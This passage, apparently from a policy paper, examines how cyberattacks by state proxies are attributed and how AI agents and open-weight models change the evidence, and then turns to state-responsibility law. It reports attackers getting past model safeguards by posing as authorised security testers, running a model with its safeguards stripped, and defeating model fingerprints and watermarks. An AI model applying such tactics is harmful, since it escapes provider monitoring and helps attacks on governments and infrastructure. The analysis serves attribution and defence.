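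After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wagner became too large and too useful to hide. In September 2022 Prigozhin admitted that he had founded it. He recruited openly in Russian prisons and quarrelled in public with the defence ministry. In June 2023 the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused, and on 23 June he began a mutiny. His men took over the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, but he called off the mutiny the next day.

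On 27 June Putin said that the state had fully financed Wagner, paying just over 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. Two weeks later he told the newspaper Kommersant that Wagner did not exist, meaning that it had no legal status. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August. The defence ministry took over most of Wagner's work in Africa through a new force, the Africa Corps. This force is openly part of the ministry, so Russia cannot plausibly deny its link to it.

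Putin took nine years to admit that the Russian state funded Wagner, although journalists had established the main facts long before and the United States had imposed sanctions on the group in 2017. He admitted it to show that Prigozhin had owed everything to the state, not because evidence forced him to. A victim that waits for a sponsor to confess may therefore have to wait until the sponsor and the proxy fall out.

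### Conti and KillNet

Conti was a Russian-speaking criminal gang that locked organisations' computers and demanded a ransom to unlock them. In 2021 it disabled much of Ireland's public health service. Like the other tolerated gangs in the Chatham House study, it avoided victims in Russia and its allies.

Russia had shown that it could act against such gangs if it wanted to. In January 2022 its security service, the FSB, announced that it had arrested 14 members of another gang, REvil, at the request of the United States. This is useful evidence of toleration, because it suggests that Russia could also act against the gangs it leaves alone. According to Hakmeh and colleagues, Russia has shown no sign since the invasion of investigating the large amount of cybercrime that comes from its territory, and denies responsibility for it.

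On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began, Conti announced its full support for the Russian government and threatened the critical infrastructure of anyone who attacked Russia. It toned the statement down within hours, but two days later a Ukrainian with access to its systems began publishing its internal chats. The first batch contained about 60,000 messages. Most concerned salaries, software and victims, but a few suggested contact with the FSB, including an exchange about obtaining material on a journalist investigating the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

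Judging by the chats, some members seem to have done favours for the security services, while the gang as a whole chose its own victims for money. When Britain imposed sanctions on several members in February 2023, it said only that key figures were "highly likely" to have links with Russian intelligence and had "likely" received tasks from it. Conti had closed by then, and its members had moved to other gangs.

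KillNet, which also appeared in 2022, sought more attention and was less capable. It overloaded the websites of governments, hospitals and airports in countries that supported Ukraine, usually briefly, and boasted about this on the messaging service Telegram. Russian media gave such groups publicity, a form of support that takes little effort. Little if anything in KillNet's public record shows whether an official picked its targets. The timing of its attacks doesn't settle the question, because sympathisers and intelligence services can both respond to the same news about arms deliveries.

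CARR, a group that looked similar from the outside, left better evidence. In 2022, the security company Mandiant noticed that CARR and similar groups had published stolen files within a day of GRU hackers wiping the victims' computers, which is difficult to do without being in touch with the hackers. The charges came in December 2025 and named Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian woman who had been extradited to the United States. Prosecutors say that by then CARR had gone beyond overloading websites and had damaged control systems at American water utilities and caused an ammonia leak at a meat plant.

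### Handala, a ministry posing as activists

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian activist group. On 11 March 2026, shortly after war broke out between the United States and Iran, it claimed responsibility for an attack that had wiped thousands of computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical technology. It said it was retaliating for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies. Eight days later the Justice Department called Handala's activity "faketivist" and announced that it had seized four websites, which it said Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had been running.

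If that is correct, Handala was a name used by a government agency, not a proxy. This would match the disguised version of the attack on B's grid, except that the agency posed as activists instead of criminals. The claim rests on three links between the four websites: they shared sites for leaking stolen data, they used ranges of Iranian internet addresses, and they followed the same method of stealing files, destroying systems and then publicizing the damage. Two of the sites belonged to an earlier persona that had claimed thefts from the Albanian government in 2022. Albania blamed Iran at the time and broke off diplomatic relations, and Iran rejected the charge.

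The persona was vulnerable because it reused parts of an old operation. None of the three links proves much alone, and a forger could imitate the method, but together they connected the new name to an operation that governments had already attributed. This is also why the announcement could follow the Stryker attack so quickly. According to SecurityWeek, security researchers already regarded Handala as a cover for a hacking team working for the ministry.

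The National (2026) reported that Handala replied on Telegram within hours of the seizure, saying it was more than a website. A real activist group would probably have said the same, so the reply is no evidence of whether Handala is one.

### Ukraine's volunteers and America's contractors

Ukraine recruited its own irregulars online. On 26 February 2022 its minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an "IT army" on Twitter and linked to a Telegram channel where recruits would receive tasks. The first list named 31 Russian targets, including ministries, banks and the gas company Gazprom. The channel gained about 300,000 subscribers, many of them abroad, and its organisers distributed software that let people with no particular skill help overload Russian websites.

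In Maurer's terms this was orchestration. The government called for volunteers openly, so it could not plausibly deny having done so, although it was less clear who chose the targets from day to day. Hakmeh and colleagues mention the IT Army without examining it, and say that the nature and implications of such relationships differ significantly from those of the "malicious" proxies they study. Ukraine's cause was different because it was defending itself against an invasion, but its volunteers used the same method as KillNet, and an agreement that restricted the use of volunteers for overloading attacks would apply to both. A rule that applied only to malicious proxies would let each government decide that its own proxies were not malicious.

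The United States has moved towards using contractors more openly. On 12 August 2026, two weeks before the QTFY announcement, Trump signed a memorandum that will let vetted companies hack foreign criminal organisations. According to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), the companies will work under the "direction, control, and oversight" of the federal government, and the memorandum has a classified annex. American firms had helped with such operations for years, but mostly in support roles, according to WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*. The memorandum does not go as far as licensing "privateers", which two Republican congressmen had proposed.

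This is delegation, with tighter formal state control than the FBI describes in Nanjing. The United States has announced the programme and accepted that the government will direct it. Individual operations may still be secret, so a foreign government that finds an American company in a network will have to work out whether the company was acting under the programme, for another client or on its own.

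The choice of targets could also cause trouble. The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad* reports that the programme excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or work wholly at its direction. A gang like Conti, which chose most of its own victims and did occasional favours for an intelligence service, would seem to remain an eligible target. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, suggests Qilin, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, as a first target. Washington would regard such an operation as law enforcement against criminals, but Moscow could describe it, with some justification, as an attack inside Russia by an American proxy.

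### What exposed the links, and how long it took

| Case | Active from | First public evidence of a state link | Official accusation or admission | What exposed the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTFY | 2018 | August 2026 | August 2026, by the United States | Payments, reused accounts, traces of users |
| i-Soon | 2016 or earlier | February 2024 | March 2025, by the United States | Leaked company files |
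| Wagner | 2014 | 2015 | June 2023, by Putin | Reporters, abandoned equipment, a mutiny |
| Conti | 2020 | February 2022 | February 2023, by Britain | A boast, then leaked chats |
| CARR | 2022 | September 2022 | December 2025, by US prosecutors | Timing of leaks, an arrest abroad |
| Handala | 2023 | Before March 2026 | March 2026, by the United States | Reused websites, addresses and methods |

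The official dates in the table are for the most specific statement about the state's role, although governments had accused or punished Wagner earlier. Those statements came two to nine years after the activity began. Part of the delay was the time needed to discover the state's role, and part was the time before a government chose to speak about it. The FBI had Chinese addresses for QTFY in 2019, and Mandiant published its evidence on CARR three years before the charges. An agreement could do little to make evidence appear sooner, but it could shorten the second part of the delay by requiring the parties to report what they find.

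Most of the evidence exists because the proxies operated as organisations for several years. Companies pay salaries and send invoices, and gangs keep chat logs and reuse accounts that once worked. A proxy that a state assembled for one attack and then dissolved would leave much less evidence. The table also omits the best-hidden proxies, so the range of two to nine years before exposure covers only proxies that were found out.

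Luck played a large part too. The Conti leak happened because a Ukrainian had access to the gang's systems when Russia invaded, and the i-Soon leak happened because someone had a grievance or some other motive that is still unknown. B can't count on a similar leak after a blackout.

### What takedowns have achieved

If B can't reach A, it can still act against the proxy. Hakmeh and colleagues examine what happened when Ukraine and its allies acted against groups linked to Russia, mainly between 2022 and 2024. Police and companies seized servers and domains, governments imposed sanctions, and courts issued indictments and arrest warrants. In July 2025, for instance, Operation Eastwood took down more than 100 servers of NoName057(16), an activist group to which prosecutors attribute over 1,500 attacks. Germany and Spain issued warrants for seven suspected members.

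The researchers conclude that such measures brought tactical successes but did not strategically degrade the hackers' capabilities. Groups found new hosting companies, registered new domains and changed how they received payment. When a group broke up, its members joined another or started a new one. The researchers partly blame the allies' fragmented response, in which agencies work under different laws and mandates. They put more blame on the allies' failure to go after the businesses that all the groups depend on, such as hosting providers and cryptocurrency exchanges.

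The best evidence that takedowns can work is the case of LockBit, a ransomware gang. In February 2024 an international operation seized its systems and published its internal data. LockBit was back online soon afterwards, but the criminals who had rented its software no longer trusted it. Its activity fell sharply and the gang never really recovered, although some observers had taken its quick return as proof that takedowns do not work. Exposing the gang's customers seems to have hurt it more than seizing its machines. That suggests takedowns work better against proxies whose business depends on trust than against volunteer groups like NoName057(16), whose members are easy to replace.

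Continued activity does not prove that these operations failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. The Chinese contractors' networks followed a similar pattern over a longer period. According to Uren, US authorities disrupted one network in December 2023, nearly two years after it started, and a second in September 2024, after it had run for more than four years. QTFY was the third. A sister network of the first has more than doubled in size since the first was disrupted. Uren still thinks the operations are worth doing, and expects networks to be repeatedly found, disrupted and rebuilt.

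Maurer predicted that states would respond to this kind of pressure by controlling their proxies more tightly if the consequences were serious enough. He thought milder consequences would probably lead the hackers to spend a little more time and money on hiding their tracks. In the Russian and Chinese cases since then, the proxies have borne most of the consequences. They lost servers, domains and sometimes their freedom to travel, while their sponsors could hire or tolerate someone else.

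## What evidence an open-weight model removes and what remains

Payments, leaked chats, reused websites and quarrels with sponsors exposed the proxies in the last section, without any records from AI companies. Such records are a newer source of evidence, which exists only because hackers now do much of their work through hosted models. When a state runs an open-weight model on its own machines, investigators do not get those records. The older kinds of evidence remain, although AI has weakened some of them whether hackers use hosted or open-weight models.

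### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted model has an account for each user, with contact details and usually a means of payment. It can log the time and internet address of each request. It can also see the prompts, the model's replies, and any files or tools the user connects to the model. When agents do the hacking, the prompts and replies are a running record of the operation, including the targets, what the agents found and what the person in charge decided.

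Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user, labelled GTG-20006, who was spying on Ukrainian and other European governments and on makers of military drones. Anthropic could see the online handle of a Russian-speaking operator, the tools the operator had built, and more than 20 organisations that appeared in the operator's plans, scouting or live intrusions. Each victim could see only the attack on its own network, and an organisation that was still only a planned target could see nothing. Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links the user to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

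A provider tends to know what a user did better than who the user was, because account details can identify the wrong party. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole an organisation's access key, a password-like string that lets software use a hosted model at the key holder's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the account details would have led to the organisation whose key was stolen.

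How much of this evidence disappears depends on where the model runs, since many people use open-weight models through an online service.

| Evidence | Hosted model | Open-weight model through an online service | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment for the model | Held by the provider | Held by the service | None, though a rented server has an account of its own |
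| Prompts and replies | The provider can log them | The service can log them | Only on the user's disks |
| Times when a person gave instructions | The provider can log them | The service can log them | Only on the user's disks |
| Addresses the user connected from | The provider can log them | The service can log them | None, unless the user rents the server |
| Attack traffic and malware | On the victim's network | On the victim's network | On the victim's network |

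The first four rows matter most for the last column. The records in those rows may still exist, but the suspect holds them and can delete them.

### The campaign Anthropic found in 2025

The best-known attribution from a provider's own records began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it mapped their operation, closed accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers had told the model they worked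 for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Its full report did not explain this confidence. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and the targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The users mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

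The working hours alone are weak evidence, since Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone. The holiday narrows the list of possible countries somewhat. But only the provider was well placed to see these patterns. Agents can attack at any hour, so the times in a victim's logs mostly reflect when the software was running. In one sequence in Anthropic's report, Claude worked for between one and four hours and the human operator for between two and ten minutes. Only the operator's minutes follow office hours, and they show up in the prompts, which the provider can see.

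Critics complained that outsiders could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as addresses and file signatures, that would let other organisations search their networks for the same attacker. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research laboratories that had agreements with it.

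Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence. His charge is about motive and does not show that the attribution was wrong, but a government that Anthropic accuses could easily repeat it. Anthropic is an American company that competes with open models, refuses Chinese-controlled customers, and has the only complete set of logs. Its analysts reached their conclusion from good records, but everyone else had to decide whether to trust the company.

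Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a big American provider, since they have their own models and the provider was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than their own models. Spies kept using Claude after Anthropic publicized the case, as GTG-20006 did, which suggests that they accepted the risk of exposure. As open-weight models improve, they will have less reason to accept that risk.

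### The Taiwan intrusion of July 2026

In early July 2026, AI agents, up to eight at a time, spent four days breaking into Taiwanese government systems. Dream, an Israeli security company, found the operation through a 160-megabyte online archive of 1,395 files that the agents had generated. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents launched 12 waves of attacks, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

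Dream had what it called the operation's "complete operational workspace", which is more than most victims recover. It still could not determine which model had powered the agents, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026. It identified only Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source agent frameworks. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools and passes tasks between agents, and the same framework can work with a model running on a local computer or in a provider's data centre.

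CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* refers to open-source AI models, but the open-source frameworks the attackers used do not establish that the model was open too. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the intrusion as an authorised security test. This does not show that the model was open either, because hackers have deceived Claude, a closed model, in the same way. The Taiwan case is good evidence that investigators can recover most of an operation without learning which model it used, but it is not a confirmed attack with an open-weight model.

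The files did not identify the attackers either. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan. Dream concluded that the operator worked in Chinese but did not name a state or a known group. Taiwan's digital ministry said only that the attack came from an "overseas source" and combined manual work with agents (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Experts cited in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (Liu) thought a link to China highly probable but left open whether the instigator was "public or private", which is the question that matters for a use commitment.

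Anthropic and Dream reached such different conclusions partly because they had different evidence. Anthropic could track accounts, addresses and targets over weeks and compare them with earlier state operations. Dream had a detailed record of four days but nothing linking it to a customer. Without the name of the model, Dream could not tell which provider, if any, might have more evidence. The companies may also differ in what they are willing to say publicly. Dream would not officially name the victim, although journalists easily identified it.

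### Chinese state-affiliated groups and DeepSeek

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, has evidence from more groups but less detail about each. In August 2026 it said that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated report, gives no figures to support this claim, so the increase could reflect better detection or changes unrelated to AI.

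TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's family of open-weight models, throughout their operations. One group used it to write code that exploits software flaws, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. In a third case, the researchers could say only that hackers had used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, in an attack on a Taiwanese firm's email. They said it was not always possible to tell which model hackers had used.

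It is unclear from the account whether these groups ran DeepSeek themselves or used the developer's online service. This matters because, if they used the service, DeepSeek could have logs much like Anthropic's. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined such a case in 2026. It found a hacker running the Hermes framework with DeepSeek through the developer's service, and trying American models through an intermediary that made the connection harder to trace. OpenAI's safety systems had already disabled an account that the company believes belonged to the same campaign.

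*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that attacks with Chinese AI are harder to trace because the companies behind it do not report criminal use of their products. This argument concerns companies' willingness to disclose, so it also applies to their hosted services, where logs may exist but a foreign investigator cannot get them. B would have a similar difficulty if A were the United States. An American provider that readily exposes Chinese or Russian spies might be slower to expose an operation by its own government, which may also be its customer and can order it to keep quiet.

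A state with a cooperative AI company at home may therefore not need an open-weight model to keep foreigners from seeing its logs. It would need one only to hide the operation from the company too, or to give the work to a proxy it does not want linked to a domestic account.

### LameHug and CopyCop

In July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found that emails sent to government bodies carried a new kind of malware, which it called LameHug. The program sent written descriptions of tasks to a language model and ran the commands that the model returned. These commands collected information about the computer and searched for documents. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* links the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that CERT-UA says Russian special services control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian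 "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA gave no reasons for this attribution.

CERT-UA could identify the model because the LameHug program had to include the model's name to call it. The program used Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the online service of the American company Hugging Face (Security Affairs, *LameHug*). The Ukrainian investigators connected the program to Russian hackers, so anyone who inferred the attacker's nationality from the model's would have been wrong.

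The access keys didn't help identify the user either. According to SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, the samples contained 284 different Hugging Face keys that had appeared in a collection of leaked credentials in 2023, so they presumably belonged to strangers. Hugging Face probably still had a log of the requests, as the security company Wiz points out about malware of this type in *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*. Such a log could show where infected computers were and when the malware was active, but the requests came from the victims' machines, not the hackers'.

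This design gives investigators something to search for, according to SentinelLABS, because malware that relies on a language model must contain both a way to reach the model and the prompts to send it. SentinelLABS searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious software, and found more than 7,000 that contained access keys. Nearly all were harmless. Searching for prompts worked better, because they are written in ordinary language and often reveal what the malware's author wanted.

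Malware that carries its prompts onto the victim's computer leaves them as evidence even when it runs the model locally. PromptLock, a university experiment that researchers first took for criminal ransomware, used a downloadable OpenAI model without calling any company, and its instructions to the model were still readable in the code. When agents attack from a distance, as in Taiwan, the prompts stay with the attacker, so they are available as evidence only if somebody finds the attacker's machine or archive.

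CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is a clearer case of a group that stopped using hosted models. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow, runs it. In 2024, some of its articles contained parts of the instructions its operators had given to a commercial model. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that the network had switched to self-hosted versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, with the safeguards removed. After the switch, no provider could close the network's account or read its prompts.

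CopyCop's websites, their registration details and its recurring stories still connected it to Dougan after the change. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on documents from a European intelligence service showing that an officer in Russian military intelligence had paid him. Some of the payments came after his sites had begun to lose access to Western AI systems and he needed a replacement. Avoiding the AI companies had created an expense that left a record linking him to the state. But a propaganda network has to publish its work and runs for years, so it gives investigators far more to study than a single attack on a power grid would.

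### Fingerprints and watermarks

If nobody finds the model's name in a program, investigators can try to infer which model was used from the text it wrote. This fingerprinting relies on differences between models in phrasing, formatting and layout. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on texts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it matched new texts to the right model 97.1 per cent of the time. Much of the signal remained after another model rewrote or translated the text. Accuracy fell to around 60 per cent when the classifier had to distinguish between four sizes of the same Qwen model, where guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

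Models have similar habits when they write code, which is more relevant to hacking. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) identified with 95.4 per cent accuracy which of five models had written a C program. They also told two closely related OpenAI models apart 97.6 per cent of the time.

These figures come from tests in which the true author was always among the candidates and nobody was trying to hide it. An investigator may face a privately retrained model, a few short commands, or a program that a person has edited and a second model has cleaned up. A classifier trained to recognize five models will name one of the five even if a sixth produced the output. It can be hard to show from outside that an attacker used AI at all. In October 2025 the security company Volexity concluded with a high degree of confidence that one group had used AI, based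 on a combination of signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign. It said no single piece of data could prove it, according to The Stack.

Investigators can do much better if they gain access to the machine itself. If the model is still running, they can query it. Pasquini and colleagues' *LLMmap* (2025) distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95 per cent accuracy after as few as eight queries. If the weights are on a seized disk, investigators can compare the file with published weights, and an exact match is close to conclusive.

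A watermark is a pattern that a developer adds on purpose, for example by making a model slightly favour certain words in a way that only someone with a secret key can detect. The provider of a hosted model can add the watermark while the model generates text. The user of an open-weight model controls the software that generates the text and can skip that step, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing methods of doing this in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that they did not survive common changes to the model, such as further training or compression.

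Developers have also tried to hide secret questions and answers in a model to prove later that it is theirs. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) defeated all ten recent schemes they examined without making the model much less useful. The schemes' inventors had mostly tested these fingerprints against accidental damage, but a state that had broken an agreement would try to remove them.

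Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the file. Thousands of people may have downloaded the same file, and a mark unique to each download would lead at best to the first person who passed on a copy. Identifying the model can still link two attacks by showing that both used the same privately modified version, or help investigators work out which online service to ask for logs. It can also contradict a suspect's claim never to have had the model.

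### Are open models untraceable?

No outside company has a record of how an open-weight model is used, so nobody can interrupt the operation halfway, as Anthropic did, or see which targets come next. But an attack also needs machines, connections, tools, money and somebody to order it. These leave evidence even if the model doesn't, and the use of agents leaves more.

Agents keep extensive notes so that they can resume a task, hand it to another agent and report to the person in charge. The 1,395 files from Taiwan are one example, and Unit 42's case is a better one. The hacker in that case deleted files after use and turned off conversation storage, but the agent then opened the whole home directory to the internet while carrying out an instruction to share files. Researchers could read the target lists, the access keys and the logs of the agent's work. From these and the hacker's public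 activity on the programming site GitHub, they placed the hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, but they did not claim any link to a state.

So the record that a provider would have kept may survive on the attacker's side, but B cannot rely on finding it. Both archives came to light through mistakes that other operators can learn to avoid, and nobody can count the operations that left no public trace. In the power-cut example, it would be more dependable for B to ask the third country to preserve the rented servers before the attacker, whether A's contractor or someone else, wipes them.

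AI also spoils some evidence regardless of where the model runs. Analysts often connect attacks by recognising the same programmers' work in different pieces of malware. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes SilkParasite, a spying group that used seven families of remote-access malware against governments in Central Asia. Two had the same overall design but were written in different programming languages. Bitdefender, the security company that studied them, suspects that the hackers gave an AI the same specification twice. It says the resemblance is not conclusive, and has only medium confidence in a connection to China. GTG-20006 had agents automatically rebuild its malware whenever security products began to recognise it.

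Anthropic writes in its 2026 report that an operation's sophistication is also no longer a reliable signal of who is behind it, because lone criminals now run campaigns that used to need a team. This makes Canfil's earlier warning on this point much stronger, and the gang in the power-cut example a more believable culprit than it would have been a few years ago.

| Evidence | Where it has helped | What AI changes |
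|---|---|---|
| Servers and network traffic | QTFY's relay network | Little, since agents need machines and connections too |
| Malware and tools | CERT-UA's analysis of LameHug | Harder to recognise the same author in different programs |
| Prompts and agents' notes | LameHug, Taiwan, the Zhuhai hacker | A new kind of evidence, often in plain language |
| Choice of targets | Anthropic's 2025 case | Less telling if agents choose targets themselves |
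| Working hours | Anthropic's 2025 case | Only the human instructions follow office hours |
| Money | CopyCop | Fewer salaries, more spending on computing |
| People | i-Soon, Conti | Fewer who could talk |

The value of the evidence in the row on targets depends on how the targets were chosen. In Unit 42's case, the agent attacked systems inside China more or less indiscriminately, although its search had found far more installations of the same software in other countries. Meanwhile, the hacker spent several days working by hand against a Malaysian government body. The agent's choices reveal almost nothing about what its operator wanted, but the manual work suggests a real interest in the target. An attack on one country's power grid would be closer to the manual case, although a forger could choose targets to mislead investigators.

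### Fewer people, more computing power

Several of the older cases, including the leaks from Conti and i-Soon, came to light through the people involved. AI agents reduce the number of people who know about an operation. Klein estimated that the work Anthropic detected in 2025 would have taken a team of about ten people without agents.

A rough calculation shows how much a smaller team could reduce the risk of exposure. Suppose each person who knows about an operation has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it over the following few years. With ten people, the chance of exposure is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With two, it is just under 10 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, since a bad boss may give several employees the same reason to leak. Still, cutting the team from ten to two removes most of the risk under any similar assumption.

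An operation run by AI agents still needs more people than the attack alone suggests. Klein said that building the framework around Claude was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, and Dream's researchers thought the same about the Taiwan system. People also have to approve the operation, pay for it and read the stolen data. Contractors who build such tools for several clients are as exposed as i-Soon was. According to NDTV, another Taiwanese security company, CyCraft, found a public shared drive containing thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up of about ten people. The start-up sold hacking software to at least four groups, one of which overlaps with a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. Agents may let a state do without such firms, or they may let each firm serve more customers, so that one careless employee would expose more operations.

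Records of who uses computing power could in principle replace some of the lost evidence. A model's weights take up roughly one byte of memory per parameter at a common level of precision. The Qwen model in LameHug has 32 billion parameters, so it needs about 32 gigabytes and can run on one professional graphics card. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion and needs about 671 gigabytes, which usually requires a server with eight data-centre AI chips. Someone has to buy or rent that server, and a rental company will have records of the customer's account, payment and IP addresses. TeamT5's researchers had not recorded any attack using the more powerful Chinese model Kimi K3, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run.

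A short operation leaves only a small trace. If an eight-chip server costs $30 an hour to rent, four days cost less than $3,000, and the bill looks the same for hacking as for any other use of a language model. The model can also run on a different server from the one that contacts the victim, so B might trace the attack to a relay and never learn where the model was.

Computing records are therefore more likely to expose a poor attacker than a rich one. A gang or small contractor has to rent, borrow or steal the hardware. A's intelligence service can use a government data centre that already runs similar models for translation and analysis, where a few days of extra work would not stand out and no outsider sees the bill. If the service were posing as a gang, it could also rent a server as a gang would, which would give B another misleading clue.

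## When a proxy's act counts in law as the state's act

Even if B's investigators find out who ran the agents and who paid them, that alone doesn't make the attack on B's power grid A's act in law. A state acts only through people, and most of what people do is their own responsibility. International law therefore has rules on whose acts count as a state's, which lawyers worked out mainly for officials, soldiers and guerrillas.

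### The two elements of state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts generally treat Articles 4 to 11, on attribution, as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and accept it as binding. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN count of 163 cases that referred to the Articles between 2001 and January 2016. Two Chinese and two European scholars wrote the study and agree on what the attribution rules are, which is encouraging for any agreement that includes China.

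Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if an action or failure to act that is attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Both attribution and breach are necessary. If a government agency in A cuts off power to A's own citizens, the act is attributable to A but breaks no promise to B. If a gang with no connection to A blacks out B's cities, the gang does what A promised not to do, but its act is not attributable to A.

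The commission's commentary, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, makes clear that a breach depends on what the state promised. Breaking a treaty is a wrongful act, but breaking a non-binding political understanding, such as those the United States and China reached in 2026, is not wrongful in itself. In that case, B would have to rely on another rule that binds A, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

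A finding that A is responsible allows B to take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a trade obligation, meant to make A stop and repair the damage. Chen and colleagues stress that a government's public accusation cannot justify countermeasures by itself.

Attribution also solves part of the drafting problem in the power-cut example. If A has promised in a treaty not to "use" AI agents against B's grid, that promise covers a militia's attack with AI agents if the attack is attributable to A, even though the word "use" seems to leave it out. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, any use attributable to A is a use by A.

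### Articles 4, 5, 7, 8 and 11

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, even if it hides its connection to them. Its organs include its ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, and the people of any rank who work for them. The Russian soldiers who took over Crimea without insignia were organs of Russia. If the US Justice Department is right that Iran's intelligence ministry ran Handala, the people who used that name were organs of Iran.

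A group without official status can be an organ in fact if it depends completely on the state and has no real freedom to act independently. Chen and colleagues imagine a government that forms a team from its own officials and a private security company's employees to manage a cyber emergency, and keeps full authority over the team. KillNet would fail this test on the public evidence. CARR comes closer, since prosecutors say Russian military intelligence founded and funded it, but a group that a state founds and funds can still make its own decisions.

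Article 5 covers people and companies that are not state organs but are given some governmental authority by the state's law. Examples include an internet provider with a legal duty to carry out surveillance and a private firm with a mandate for national cyber defence. The authority can come from a statute, an executive order or a contract. International law has no settled definition of governmental authority, so Chen and colleagues use an old distinction between what a state does as a sovereign and what it does as a customer or trader.

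The American programme that lets vetted companies hack foreign criminals would probably meet this condition. The president has authorised it, the government will direct the work, and breaking into foreign networks on a government's behalf is not ordinary commerce. i-Soon would probably not meet it when it stole emails on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. QTFY is harder to judge without knowing what work the Chinese ministry entrusted to it by contract.

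Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs and bodies covered by Article 5 do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a military cyber officer uses official equipment to switch off another country's power grid without permission, that is still an act of the state. A bank break-in by the same officer purely for private gain would be a private act. The rule exists to stop governments from escaping responsibility by blaming a disobedient official.

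Most proxies have neither official status nor legal powers, so their acts come under Article 8. A state answers for private people who act on its instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct in question. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák argues that these are three separate tests, although many lawyers treat them as one:

- *Instructions* are requests or orders to do something. They need not be detailed, but an act that goes beyond them is not the state's.
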